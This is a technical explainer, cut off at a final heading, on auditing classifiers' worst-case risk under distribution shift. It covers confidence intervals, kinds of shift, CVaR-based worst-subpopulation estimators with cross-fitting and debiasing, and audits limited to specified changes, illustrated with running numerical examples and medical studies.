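# Worst-case risk audits of classifiers compared with held-out testing

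## What does a held-out test measure, and what does a worst-case audit measure?

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of several classes. For example, it might label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or a satellite image with a type of land use. Before putting a classifier to use, its developers usually run a held-out test, which measures how often it errs on labelled cases kept out of training. This estimates its error rate on more data of the same kind. The data in use may differ, for instance when a hospital adopts a model built on another hospital's patients. In a worst-case risk audit, the auditor accounts for such differences by defining a set of distributions that the classifier might be used on, then estimating or bounding its error on the worst of them.

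### Risk and the held-out test

Both evaluations use the same few quantities. The loss is the penalty for one prediction; for classification error it is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Risk is the average loss over a stated distribution of cases, so with this loss it equals the error rate. The source distribution, P, is the one that supplied the evaluation data. The deployment distribution, Q, is the one that the classifier meets in use. If X is the input, Y the true label, f the classifier and ℓ the loss, then the risk under Q is

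R(Q) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from Q,

and R(P) is the same average under P. A held-out test estimates R(P).

A classifier that makes 1,000 errors on 10,000 held-out cases has an estimated risk of 10%. If the cases are independent draws from P, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, and the test error rate has a standard deviation of √(θ(1 − θ)/m), where θ is the true error rate and m is the number of cases (Hsu, 2023, *Some uses of the binomial distribution*). Using the estimated 10% for θ gives √(0.1 × 0.9/10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side of the estimate, from about 9.4% to 10.6%. If someone repeated the test many times with fresh cases from P, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true risk R(P).

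*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this kind of normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. One alternative it describes is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated from the binomial distribution itself and contains the true value at least as often as its stated level, though it is often wider. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), a study of autism classification from brain scans, works through a test with 57 correct answers out of 60. The accuracy is 95%, and the 95% interval (by Wilson's formula, another binomial method) runs from 86.3% to 98.3%. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommends reporting a "test set bound", an upper limit on the true error rate at a chosen confidence. For 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases, the 95% limit is about 10.5%.

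All of these figures account only for sampling error, which arises from the random choice of test cases from P. They do not account for a change of distribution, and more data from P would not help. With a million cases and the same error rate, the interval would shrink to roughly 9.94% to 10.06%, but R(Q) would be as uncertain as before. *ShiftGuard* (2026) gives 95% confidence bounds on the errors of an image classifier under 315 different rules for accepting its predictions. It calls these bounds certificates, but states that they apply only to clean images from the same source as the calibration data. The paper adds that its experiments cannot verify even this limited guarantee for the official test images it used, since accuracy can change on a new test set that is nominally identical.

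The 10% average may also hide a good deal. Suppose the 10,000 cases come from four groups:

| Group | Share of source | Test cases | Errors | Error rate | Contribution to overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 6,000 | 300 | 5% | 3.0 points |
| B | 25% | 2,500 | 250 | 10% | 2.5 points |
| C | 10% | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 2.5 points |
| D | 5% | 500 | 200 | 40% | 2.0 points |

If the classifier is used where the four groups are equally common, and its error rate within each group stays the same, its risk becomes (5 + 10 + 25 + 40)/4 = 20%. That is twice the held-out figure and far outside the interval. Real data can have this structure. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of real-world shifts, treats a population as a mixture of domains whose weights can change. In its satellite imagery example, a land-use classifier was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas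 and 32.8% of those from Africa.

### Three kinds of shift

A change in the mix of groups is one way Q can differ from P. Researchers usually sort these differences by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes two equivalent ways to split that distribution. One splits it into the distribution of inputs and the distribution of labels given inputs, and the other splits it into the class frequencies and the distribution of inputs within each class.

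In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of labels given inputs stays fixed. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model to predict whether a person has a job, using census data only from people aged 25 or younger. Such a sample might come from collecting data near a college campus. The model was right 66% of the time on the general population, while a new model fitted to more data from all ages was right 73% of the time.

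Label shift occurs when class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia classifier built in August from X-rays of a population with 0.1% prevalence. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common, but an infected lung looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer.

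Outcome shift is a change in the distribution of labels given inputs. Cai and colleagues produced one by training an employment model on West Virginia data, without education as an input, and then applying it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61% because people with the same inputs had different chances of employment in the two states. When they added education to the inputs and refitted the model on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

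The categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. Suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, fewer than 1 in 100 coughing patients has it. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, about 30 in 100 coughing patients have it. So a pure label shift also changes the probability of a label given an input, and an audit that allows only covariate shift would not cover it. A change in the mix of the four groups above can also fall into different categories. If a case's group can be identified from the input, the change is a covariate shift. If it can't, as with education in the West Virginia data, the same change can appear as an outcome shift.

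Different kinds of shift need different remedies. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies classifiers that answer only some cases, using a dataset of requests to a digital assistant. When the share of requests outside the assistant's scope rose to 30%, precision under the old rule for answering fell to 0.753. Reweighting the data to match the new class frequencies brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting can't correct a shift in outcomes that leaves the inputs unchanged, because comparing old and new inputs doesn't reveal the shift, so new labels are needed.

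Outcome shift also seems to be common, at least in tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues examined 169 pairs of source and deployment populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Outcome shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of them. When an income classifier moved from California to Puerto Rico, accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and outcome shift explained 89% of the drop. When the researchers constructed a covariate shift from younger to older Californians, accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and outcome shift explained none of the drop. A revised and enlarged version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* by Wang, Liu and colleagues, also found outcome shifts to be the most common kind across 172 pairs. Liu and colleagues expect strong outcome shifts to be rarer in images and text,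 because the pixels or words usually contain most of what determines the label.

### Worst-case risk

An auditor who does not know Q can still say which distributions are worth guarding against. These make up the admissible family, written 𝒰. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, define worst-case risk as the supremum of risk over this family:

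worst-case risk = sup R(Q), over all Q in 𝒰.

The supremum is the smallest number that no member's risk exceeds. When some member is the worst, it is simply that member's risk.

The worst-case risk depends heavily on the family of distributions 𝒰. If 𝒰 contains only the source distribution, the worst-case risk in the example is 10%, which is what the held-out test estimates. If 𝒰 also contains the equal mix of the four groups, the risk is 20%. If 𝒰 contains every possible mix, the risk is 40%, because the worst mix consists entirely of group D. With no restriction, 𝒰 would include distributions made up only of cases that the classifier gets wrong, and the worst-case risk would be 100%. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that some assumption about the type and degree of shift is unavoidable, since no model can perform well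 on data that bear no resemblance to its training data. Auditors can restrict the family by the size of the subpopulations it contains, by the variables that may change, or by distance from P.

Checking each group separately finds the worst mix in this example only because risk is a weighted average of the group error rates. This does not work for every measure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so in a mixed population it also depends on comparisons between groups. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) constructed two scores to show this. The first has the higher AUROC in each of three groups and in every mix of two groups, but the lower AUROC when all three are equally common.

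Worst-case risk over distributions differs from robustness to small changes in a single input, which research on adversarial attacks usually studies. A result such as 90% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255 means that the classifier remained correct on 90% of test images after an attack that could change each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range. The attacker looks for the worst change to each image, and the evaluator then averages over images from the source distribution. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that this average gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. In an audit over distributions, the evaluator first averages the loss within each distribution and then looks for the distribution with the highest average. The individual inputs need not change. A classifier could give the same answer under every small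 alteration of every image and still err on 40% of group D. Some families of distributions combine the two ideas, such as the one in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), where the distance between distributions depends on how far the inputs move.

An audit usually needs no new data. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, proposed reusing the original evaluation data, partly because collecting a separate dataset for every possible change is expensive and sometimes impossible. A lender, for example, cannot ethically force its customers to spend differently to test a loan model. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) likewise assumes only a sample from the source distribution that is independent of the training data, which a good held-out test also requires. So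 the same 10,000 cases can yield both the 10% and the 40%. The audit measures something different and adds assumptions, here that deployment changes only the mix of groups and not the error rate within each group. Subbaswamy and colleagues also point out that reweighting can make rare events common but cannot create events that never occurred. Records from an emergency department, for example, do not allow a reliable estimate of how a model would perform in an intensive care unit.

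### Estimates, confidence bounds and proven bounds

The 40% figure is a worst-case estimate, a single best guess at the worst-case risk, and it can be too low. If the true error rate in group D is 43%, 200 errors in 500 cases would not be unusual, and an auditor who reported 40% as a ceiling would be wrong.

A confidence bound adds a margin for sampling error. To cover every mix of the four groups, the auditor needs upper limits on the groups' error rates that all hold together with 95% confidence. Group D's limit is about 45% and the other groups' limits are lower, so about 45% is a 95% confidence bound on the worst-case risk. The margin is much wider than the one for the overall error rate because only 500 cases come from group D.

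A proven bound is a mathematical statement about the true distributions and does not depend on a sample. For example, the risk of any mix of groups is at most the highest true group error rate, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. Weber and colleagues give a more general proven bound, which covers every distribution within a given distance of P and depends on the mean and variance of the loss under P. Nobody knows these two quantities exactly in practice, so the researchers also derive a confidence bound. It uses sample values plus a margin and holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a failure rate that the auditor chooses.

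In an audit, a certificate is an upper bound on worst-case risk that holds under stated assumptions, and with a stated confidence if it is computed from a sample. The literature uses the word more loosely. The certificates in *ShiftGuard* are confidence bounds that do not account for any shift. Li and colleagues use "certificate of robustness" for the smallest subpopulation size at which worst-case risk is still acceptable, which an auditor estimates from data. Their main procedure gives a worst-case estimate with a confidence interval whose coverage approaches the stated level as the sample grows. They also derive finite-sample bounds on the estimation error.

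Some audits give exact results for a fixed set of test cases. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared confidence scores for an image classifier on photographs with 15 types of artificial corruption, such as noise and blur. Fourteen comparisons had a consistent winner on the first half of the data. When the audit was run on the second half, 10 of those winners held for every mix of corruption types, one lost under at least one mix, and three were unresolved. These results are exact for the test images, but extending them to the population the images came from requires confidence bounds. According to ExecutiveGov, the US standards agency NIST makes a similar distinction for AI benchmarks in its 2026 publication AI 800-3, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy over a broader population of similar questions.

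The bound proved in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* assumes covariate shift. Without that assumption, according to the paper, the bound would need an extra term for the change in labels given inputs, and the size of that term cannot be determined from unlabelled deployment data.

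## How is a classifier's risk on its worst subpopulation estimated?

The running example has four groups that the auditor knew in advance. In practice, an auditor may have dozens of attributes for each case, such as age, income and location, and the classifier may fail on a combination that nobody thought to check. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors vary considerably between groups defined by both age and race, in ways that don't show up when patients are grouped by only one of the two. With their method, which they published in 2021 and extended in 2024, the auditor chooses the attributes and a minimum size instead of listing groups, then estimates the risk on the worst subpopulation of at least that size.

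### Subpopulations of a minimum size

The core attributes, Z, are the variables that an auditor may use to select subpopulations. The subpopulation proportion, α, is the smallest share of the source population that an admissible subpopulation may have. If P is the distribution of Z in the source population, then another distribution of Z, called Q, is admissible when

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ for some a ≥ α,

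where Q′ is the distribution of Z in the rest of the population. It follows that no value of Z can become more than 1/α times as common as it was in the source. With α = 20%, group D can grow from 5% of cases to at most 25%, and group C from 10% to at most 50%.

As in the four-group audit, only the mix may change, here the mix of attributes. What stays fixed is the conditional risk, which is the average loss among cases with given values of Z:

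μ(Z) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | Z].

In the running example, it is each group's error rate. The worst-case risk, W(α), is the highest average of μ(Z) over all admissible distributions.

To find it, the auditor fills a subpopulation with the cases of highest conditional risk until it holds a share α of the source. At α = 20%, that takes all of D, all of C and a random fifth of B. These cases contribute 2.0, 2.5 and 0.5 points to the overall error, or 5 points in total. Since they make up 20% of the population, their error rate is 5/20, or 25%. The same calculation works for other sizes:

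| α | Worst subpopulation | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Everyone | 10% |
| 50% | D, C, B and a sixth of A | 15% |
| 20% | D, C and a fifth of B | 25% |
| 10% | D and half of C | 32.5% |
| 5% | D | 40% |

So the worst-case risk is the average of the highest α-share of conditional risks. Investors use the same kind of average, called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), to measure a portfolio's loss over the worst α-share of outcomes.

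When Z is continuous, there are infinitely many subpopulations to compare. Li and colleagues avoid this search with an equivalent formula, known as the dual, that involves only one unknown number, η:

W(α) = minimum over η of { η + (1/α) E[(μ(Z) − η)₊] },

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. To see why it works, describe a subpopulation by the weight w(Z) that it gives to each value of Z, relative to the source. The weights lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1. For any η, the risk on the subpopulation is then

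E[w(Z)μ(Z)] = η + E[w(Z)(μ(Z) − η)] ≤ η + (1/α) E[(μ(Z) − η)₊].

The inequality holds because the right-hand side drops every negative term and gives every positive term the largest weight allowed. Each η therefore gives an upper limit on the worst-case risk. The limit is exact when η is the (1 − α)-quantile of the conditional risk, which separates the highest α-share from the rest. For α = 20% in the example, this quantile is 10%, and the formula gives 10% + (5% × 30% + 10% × 15%)/20% = 25%. Other choices give looser limits, such as 30% for η = 5%.

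Some auditors may find it easier to set an acceptable error rate than to choose α. They can look for the robustness threshold, α*, the smallest subpopulation proportion at which the worst-case risk is still acceptable. In the running example, if 20% error is acceptable, α* is 30%, because the worst 30% of cases (D, C and three-fifths of B) has an error rate of exactly 20%. No larger subpopulation has a higher error rate, but some smaller ones do. A lower α* is better because it means the classifier performs acceptably on smaller groups.

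An auditor can also take a weighted average of the risks at several subpopulation sizes. For example, if the risk is 25% on the worst 20% and 10% on the whole population, equal weights give (25% + 10%)/2 = 17.5%. Li and colleagues prove that a broad class of worst-case risks, including some based on distance from the source distribution, can be written as the highest of a set of such averages.

### The choice of core attributes

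The result depends heavily on what Z contains. If Z contains nothing, every subpopulation resembles the source and the worst-case error is 10% at any α. If Z contains the group, the worst-case error at α = 20% is 25%. If Z contains both the input and the true label, it reveals whether each prediction was wrong, so every conditional risk is either 0 or 1. The worst 20% of cases then includes all the errors, which are 10% of the population, and an equal number of correct predictions, so the worst-case error is 50%. At α = 10%, the worst subpopulation consists only of errors, so the worst-case error is 100%.

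These last two figures add nothing to the held-out test. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, prove that when an auditor can select cases by whether the prediction was wrong,

worst-case error = min(1, average error/α).

Anyone who knows the average error can calculate this without an audit. The formula can't reverse the ranking of two classifiers, although it can make them tie at 100%. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) reported a similar result for f-divergences, a class of measures of the difference between distributions. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) extends the result well beyond f-divergences and CVaR.

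The same problem can arise when Z contains only the input. If each input has just one correct label, as Zhai and colleagues assume, a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input is either right or wrong on it, so the conditional risk is again 0 or 1. A classifier that chooses its answers partly at random can avoid this. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, five classifiers are each 90% accurate, and no two are wrong on the same case. If the system picks one of the five at random for each case, no case has more than a 20% chance of error. The worst-case error at α = 10% is therefore 20%, compared with 100% for each classifier alone.

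The core attributes thus determine which errors count as a pattern. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) makes this point by comparing two uses of CVaR. CVaR of individual losses does not distinguish high losses scattered across many kinds of case from high losses concentrated on one kind that the classifier consistently mishandles. CVaR of conditional risks does, because losses are first averaged within each kind of case, so scattered errors largely average out and consistent ones remain.

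On the other hand, attributes that are too coarse can hide failures. Adding an attribute to Z never lowers the worst-case risk, because every earlier subpopulation is still available. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) proves a matching result for a policy's effects on the people it affects worst, and gives an example from a French experiment on job counselling. In the example, a hypothetical switch from privately run to publicly run counselling would raise re-employment within six months by an estimated 1.22 percentage points on average, though the 90% interval included zero. Using the full set of background variables, Kallus found with 90% confidence that the average effect was negative for a subpopulation of about 56%. Using only age, high-school dropout status, African national origin and residence in the Paris region, Kallus detected no significant harm.

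An auditor needs attributes that are detailed enough to separate good performance from bad without simply identifying individual errors. Including the label with a few other attributes can be reasonable if class frequencies may change, because the audit then covers label shift as well as changes in the other attributes.

### From audit data to an estimate

If Z has only a few values, the auditor can use each group's observed error rate as its conditional risk. With many attributes, most combinations appear once or not at all. The data show whether the classifier was wrong on each case, but not how often it would be wrong on similar cases. Li and colleagues estimate this with a second model, g, which predicts the classifier's loss from Z. The full procedure is as follows:

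1. Divide the audit data into K equal parts, called folds, and set one fold aside.
2. On the other folds, fit g(Z) to the observed losses by minimising the squared error. Any machine-learning method can do this. Li and colleagues use gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones.
3. Estimate q, the (1 − α)-quantile of the predicted risks, from the same folds. This step needs core attributes but no labels.
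4. On the fold set aside, apply the dual formula to g(Z). This gives the average of the highest α-share of predicted risks.
5. Correct for errors in these predictions. For each case in the fold with g(Z) ≥ q, take the observed loss minus the predicted loss and multiply it by 1/α. Add up the results, divide by the number of cases in the fold, and add this correction to the figure from step 4.
6. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, and average the K results.

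Fitting g on some folds and applying it to another is called cross-fitting. A flexible model can fit chance errors as if they were patterns, so if the auditor fitted g and evaluated the tail on the same cases, the "worst subpopulation" might consist largely of cases that the classifier happened to get wrong. Rotating the folds lets every case contribute to the final estimate.

Step 5, debiasing, corrects the predicted error rate using the observed errors. Suppose a fold has 2,000 cases and α is 20%. The model g predicts an average error rate of 22% for the 400 cases with the highest predicted risk. If the classifier was wrong on 100 of those 400, the observed rate is 25%, and the correction adds 3 points to bring the estimate to 25%. In effect, the debiased estimate is the observed error rate among the cases that g ranks as worst.

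The 2021 version of the method had no such correction. Li and colleagues split the data in two, fitted g on one half, applied the dual formula to the other, and then swapped the halves. The result is a plug-in estimate, so any error in g's predictions directly affects it. The debiased estimate is less sensitive to such errors. Under the conditions of the 2024 paper, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of audit cases, even if the error of g shrinks only slightly faster than 1/n^(1/3). With 100 times as much data, the first rate reduces error tenfold and the second by a factor of about 4.6. The approach builds on the cross-fitted estimator that Jeong and Namkoong developed in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) for the worst average treatment effect over subpopulations of a given size.

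The procedure also yields an estimate of variability, σ, and the 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96σ/√n. In large samples, the interval is guaranteed 95% coverage if g becomes accurate fast enough and conditional risk varies smoothly around the quantile. Conditional risk doesn't vary smoothly in the running example, because each group has a single error rate. Kallus needs a similar condition and explains that discrete values cause difficulty only when α falls exactly on a boundary between them, which in the example means at 5%, 15% or 40%. The upper end of the interval is at best an approximate confidence bound.

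Li and colleagues argue that a similar estimator by Subbaswamy and colleagues is biased because it estimates the quantile separately, and that the proof supporting it is wrong. However, Kallus also estimates the quantile separately, in a formula of the same form, and proves that the resulting intervals have the right coverage in large samples. Estimating the quantile separately therefore need not be a flaw, although the proof by Subbaswamy and colleagues may still be wrong.

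### Why small groups are hard to audit

A small α leaves few cases in the tail, which widens the margin of error. In the running example, the 95% margin is 0.6 points for the overall error rate, 1.9 points for the worst 20% of cases and 4.3 points for the worst 5%. For a group making up 1% of the data, with the same 40% error rate as the worst 5%, the margin would be nearly 10 points. These figures assume the auditor already knows which cases are the worst.

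*Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (2026) shows that when losses cannot exceed a fixed maximum, the number of cases needed to estimate CVaR within a margin ε is proportional to 1/(αε²), and that no method can improve on this rate in general. Reducing α from 20% to 1% therefore takes about 20 times as much data for the same precision. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about guarantees for individual groups. If an auditor samples cases in proportion to their frequency, a guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of cases needs 100 times as many cases as an audit of that group alone.

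Losses with no maximum, such as cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, can require more data. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) proves error bounds for such losses, and these bounds grow in proportion to 1/α. When the loss has finite variance, keeping the same bound after halving α takes four times as much data.

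Errors in g also matter more at small α. In the analysis by Li and colleagues, the average absolute error of g can affect the result by up to 2/α times that error. If g is off by 1 percentage point on average, the effect could be as large as 10 points at α = 20% and 40 points at α = 5%. This limit is pessimistic because it allows for g being accurate on most cases and badly wrong on the few that affect the result.

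Li and colleagues' finite-sample bounds are hard to use in practice. One depends on the complexity of the set of possible models for g, so it becomes uninformative for large neural networks. Another replaces complexity with the prediction error of g on fresh data, which can be small even for a large network, but it contains a term that shrinks only as 1/n^(1/4). Both include a constant that the theorems do not specify, as well as the gap between the true conditional risk and the best available model, which the auditor cannot observe directly. An auditor would need further work or assumptions to turn either bound into a numerical certificate.

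The fitted model can also obscure a small group's risk by averaging it with that of neighbouring groups. Suppose g predicts the pooled error rate of groups C and D, 30%, for both. At α = 15% the estimate is still correct, because the worst subpopulation consists of exactly these two groups. At α = 5%, the estimate is 30% but the true worst-case error is 40%. Debiasing does not help here, because 30% is correct on average for the two groups together and the correction is therefore about zero. Debiasing can adjust the level of predicted risk among the selected cases, but the auditor cannot learn from it that g selected the wrong ones.

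This kind of mistake makes a classifier look safer than it is, because the cases g selects cannot have a higher true risk than the worst subpopulation of the same size. Kallus proves the corresponding result for policy effects. Apart from sampling error, the debiased estimate does not overstate the harm to the worst-affected group, even when the model of individual effects is wrong. This makes the estimate useful for showing that a policy is harmful. In an audit, a high estimate is good evidence of a problem, but a low one may only reflect a poor choice of g.

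Li and colleagues found signs of underestimation for one satellite-image classifier, where the fitted risks fell well short of the most extreme observed losses. Some of this gap is expected because a conditional risk is an average of individual losses, but they acknowledge that simple versions of g may consistently underestimate the tail. Their classifier experiments used cross-entropy or hinge loss. They note that conditional risk is harder to estimate with the 0–1 loss behind ordinary error rates, and leave a thorough study of it to future work.

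The same difficulties affect estimates of α*. Li and colleagues estimate it by calculating the plug-in worst-case risk at different values of α and narrowing down where it crosses the acceptable level. This search works because the plug-in risk never rises as α increases. Sampling error can make debiased estimates rise in places, so Kallus sorts them into decreasing order. In the running example, worst-case estimates 1 point too low would put α* at about 27%, when the true value is 30%. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, either the estimate is within a calculable relative error of α* or α* lies below a floor that the auditor sets in advance. This error bound grows as the floor approaches zero, and they conjecture that no method can avoid this.

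If the auditor only needs to know whether any sizeable group falls below a required standard, a hypothesis test may be enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tests the hypothesis that a model meets the standard on every subgroup above a minimum prevalence. The auditor can adapt the sampling as results come in and does not have to identify the worst subgroup or estimate its accuracy. Failing to reject the hypothesis does not prove that every group meets the standard.

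### Tests on simulated and medical data

Li and colleagues checked the method on simulated data for which they could calculate the right answer. Each case had five independent, normally distributed inputs and one of two labels. A linear rule determined the label, but it was reversed for the 5% of cases with the highest values of the first input. The first input was the only core attribute, and α was 30%. The researchers measured the hinge loss of a fixed linear classifier, which penalises wrong answers and also correct ones that fall too close to the decision boundary.

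The experiment tested the plug-in estimator on between 1,000 and 256,000 cases, doubling the number each time and repeating each run 40 times. The estimates converged towards the true value of 0.647, which is an average hinge loss, not an error rate. This supports the claim that the plug-in estimate becomes accurate with enough data. The test was fairly easy, though, with one attribute and a tail six times the size of the reversed group. It also did not cover the debiased estimator or the coverage of that estimator's intervals.

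The warfarin study used records of 4,788 patients whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. Predicting a dose is a regression problem, so the loss was the squared error in predicting the square root of the dose. Earlier research had found that a linear model predicted doses better on average than several more complex methods. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether it did poorly on some patients. They included all the recorded patient features in Z and compared linear regression, ridge regression (a variant that keeps the coefficients small), boosted trees and random forests.

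The linear model performed about as well as the others even on the worst 5% of patients, which supports choosing it for its simplicity. But all four did badly on this group, with losses up to six times the average. The loss is a squared error, so the typical error was up to about 2.4 times as large. The worst 5% is only about 240 patients, and g had to identify them using every available feature. The published error bars show how much the results varied over 50 random runs, so they may understate the uncertainty about a new population of patients.

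## How can an audit be limited to specified changes in the world?

An auditor who searches for the worst subpopulation may find one that reflects changes nobody expects. Suppose a hospital is considering a diagnostic model built elsewhere, and the hospital's patients resemble those in the source data but its doctors order blood tests more readily. When Subbaswamy and colleagues audited a diagnostic model and let the whole distribution of inputs change, the worst 60% of patients had a markedly different mix of ages from the full sample. That result is of little use to a hospital whose patients match the source data in age. When the researchers let only test ordering change, the mix of ages stayed the same.

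### Fixed, changeable and dependent variables

To set up such an audit, the auditor sorts the variables, including the label, into three sets. The fixed variables, F, keep their source distribution. The changeable variables, C, may become more or less common among cases with the same F. The dependent variables, D, are all the others, and they respond to F and C in the same way as before. The source distribution then splits into three factors:

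P(F, C, D) = P(F) × P(C | F) × P(D | C, F).

An admissible deployment distribution changes only the distribution of the changeable variables, C, given the fixed variables, F. In a study of models for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, Subbaswamy and colleagues treated demographics and sepsis status as fixed, whether a test was ordered as changeable, and vital signs and test results as dependent on the other variables. If F is empty and C contains all the inputs, the method covers covariate shift.

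A change in test ordering is not a covariate shift, even though the test order is an input. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, use a simulated example that is small enough to work through by hand. Half of the patients have a disease, and doctors test 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. Test results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.5 for sick patients and −0.5 for healthy ones. A classifier trained on plenty of such data labels every untested patient healthy, because most of them are. It labels a tested patient sick unless the result is below about −1. Its error rates are:

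| | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients | 69% | 0% |
| Sick patients | 7% | 100% |

Overall, the classifier is right about 75% of the time. If doctors began testing 88% of sick patients and 50% of healthy ones, the share of tested patients who are sick would fall from 73% to 64%. A test order would then be weaker evidence of disease, so the distribution of labels given inputs would change too.

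The auditor also has to choose F carefully. If doctors test older patients more often and the auditor leaves age out of F, giving more weight to tested patients also makes the population older, so the audit mixes a change in testing with a change in patients' ages. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that a shift in C given F can represent a real change of policy if F contains every variable that C does not affect and if no unrecorded variable influences several of the recorded ones. They also give a version of this result for data with unrecorded common causes, but it requires more knowledge of how the variables are connected.

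### The worst conditional subpopulation

Let h(C, F) be the fraction of cases with given values of C and F that the auditor includes in a subpopulation. It lies between 0 and 1. The worst-case risk is then

maximum over h of (1/α) E[h(C, F) μ(C, F)], subject to E[h(C, F) | F] = α for every value of F,

where μ(C, F) is the conditional risk. The core attributes are C and F together, as in an ordinary subpopulation audit, and the constraint is the only addition. It forces the auditor to take the same share α of cases at every value of F, which leaves the distribution of F unchanged. Since the constraint only removes options, it can't raise the worst-case risk.

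In the laboratory example, untested sick patients make up about 13% of the population. Without the constraint, an audit at α = 13% selects only these patients, so everyone selected is sick and the error rate is 100%. If disease status is fixed, half of the selected patients must be healthy. The worst case then consists of tested healthy patients and untested sick ones, and the error rate is about 85%.

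The dual formula changes in one respect. The single threshold η becomes a function of the fixed variables:

worst-case risk = minimum over η of E[η(F) + (1/α)(μ(C, F) − η(F))₊].

The best η(F) is the (1 − α)-quantile of conditional risk among cases with that value of F. When F includes something continuous, such as age, the auditor estimates this function by quantile regression, which predicts a quantile from other variables. With cross-fitting as before, and with g as the fitted conditional risk and ℓ as the observed loss, the estimate is the average over the fold set aside of

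η(F) + (1/α)(g(C, F) − η(F))₊ + (1/α) 1{g(C, F) ≥ η(F)} (ℓ − g(C, F)),

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last term is the debiasing correction.

With this method, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared two sepsis models, an ordinary random forest and one trained to be stable under changes in test ordering, on 10,000 emergency patients. The stable model's advantage grew as α fell and became statistically significant at α = 10% and below. In the ordinary model's worst subpopulations, sepsis and test orders became less correlated as α fell. The researchers concluded that this model would do worse in hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively, although even doubling the testing rate reduced accuracy only slightly. These figures are worst-case estimates with approximate confidence intervals.

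### Is the estimator debiased?

Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate the quantile η separately, so Li and colleagues argue that their risk estimate needs a correction for errors in η as well as in g. Li and colleagues reject the proof meant to show that small errors in the fitted models have no first-order effect on the estimate, a property known as Neyman orthogonality. They object that the proof relies on Danskin's theorem, which concerns the derivative of an optimal value, although the formula contains no optimisation once η is a separate model. Subbaswamy and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

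The algebra nevertheless favours the estimator. In the formula above, g cancels out except where it decides which cases to select, which leaves

η(F) + (1/α) 1{g(C, F) ≥ η(F)} (ℓ − η(F)).

Suppose η is 1 percentage point too high everywhere. The first term rises by 1 point. The second falls by 1/α points for each selected case, and since a share α of cases is selected, its average falls by 1 point, which cancels the rise. The only remaining effect comes from cases with conditional risks between the correct threshold and the wrong one, and it is small because those risks are so close to the threshold. Small errors in g have a similarly small effect because they misplace only cases near the threshold. So the estimator appears to be debiased, which agrees with Kallus's result for a formula of the same form. The complaint about Danskin's theorem may be fair, but the conclusion doesn't depend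 on that theorem.

The cancellation requires that few cases lie exactly at the threshold. A binary test order violates this condition, because patients with the same F then have only two possible conditional risks, and the threshold must equal one of them. Subbaswamy and colleagues break the ties by adding a random amount between 0 and ε to each predicted risk, and they prove that this changes the worst-case risk by at most ε. In the sepsis study, ε was 0.00001, or a thousandth of a percentage point.

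### Parametric families

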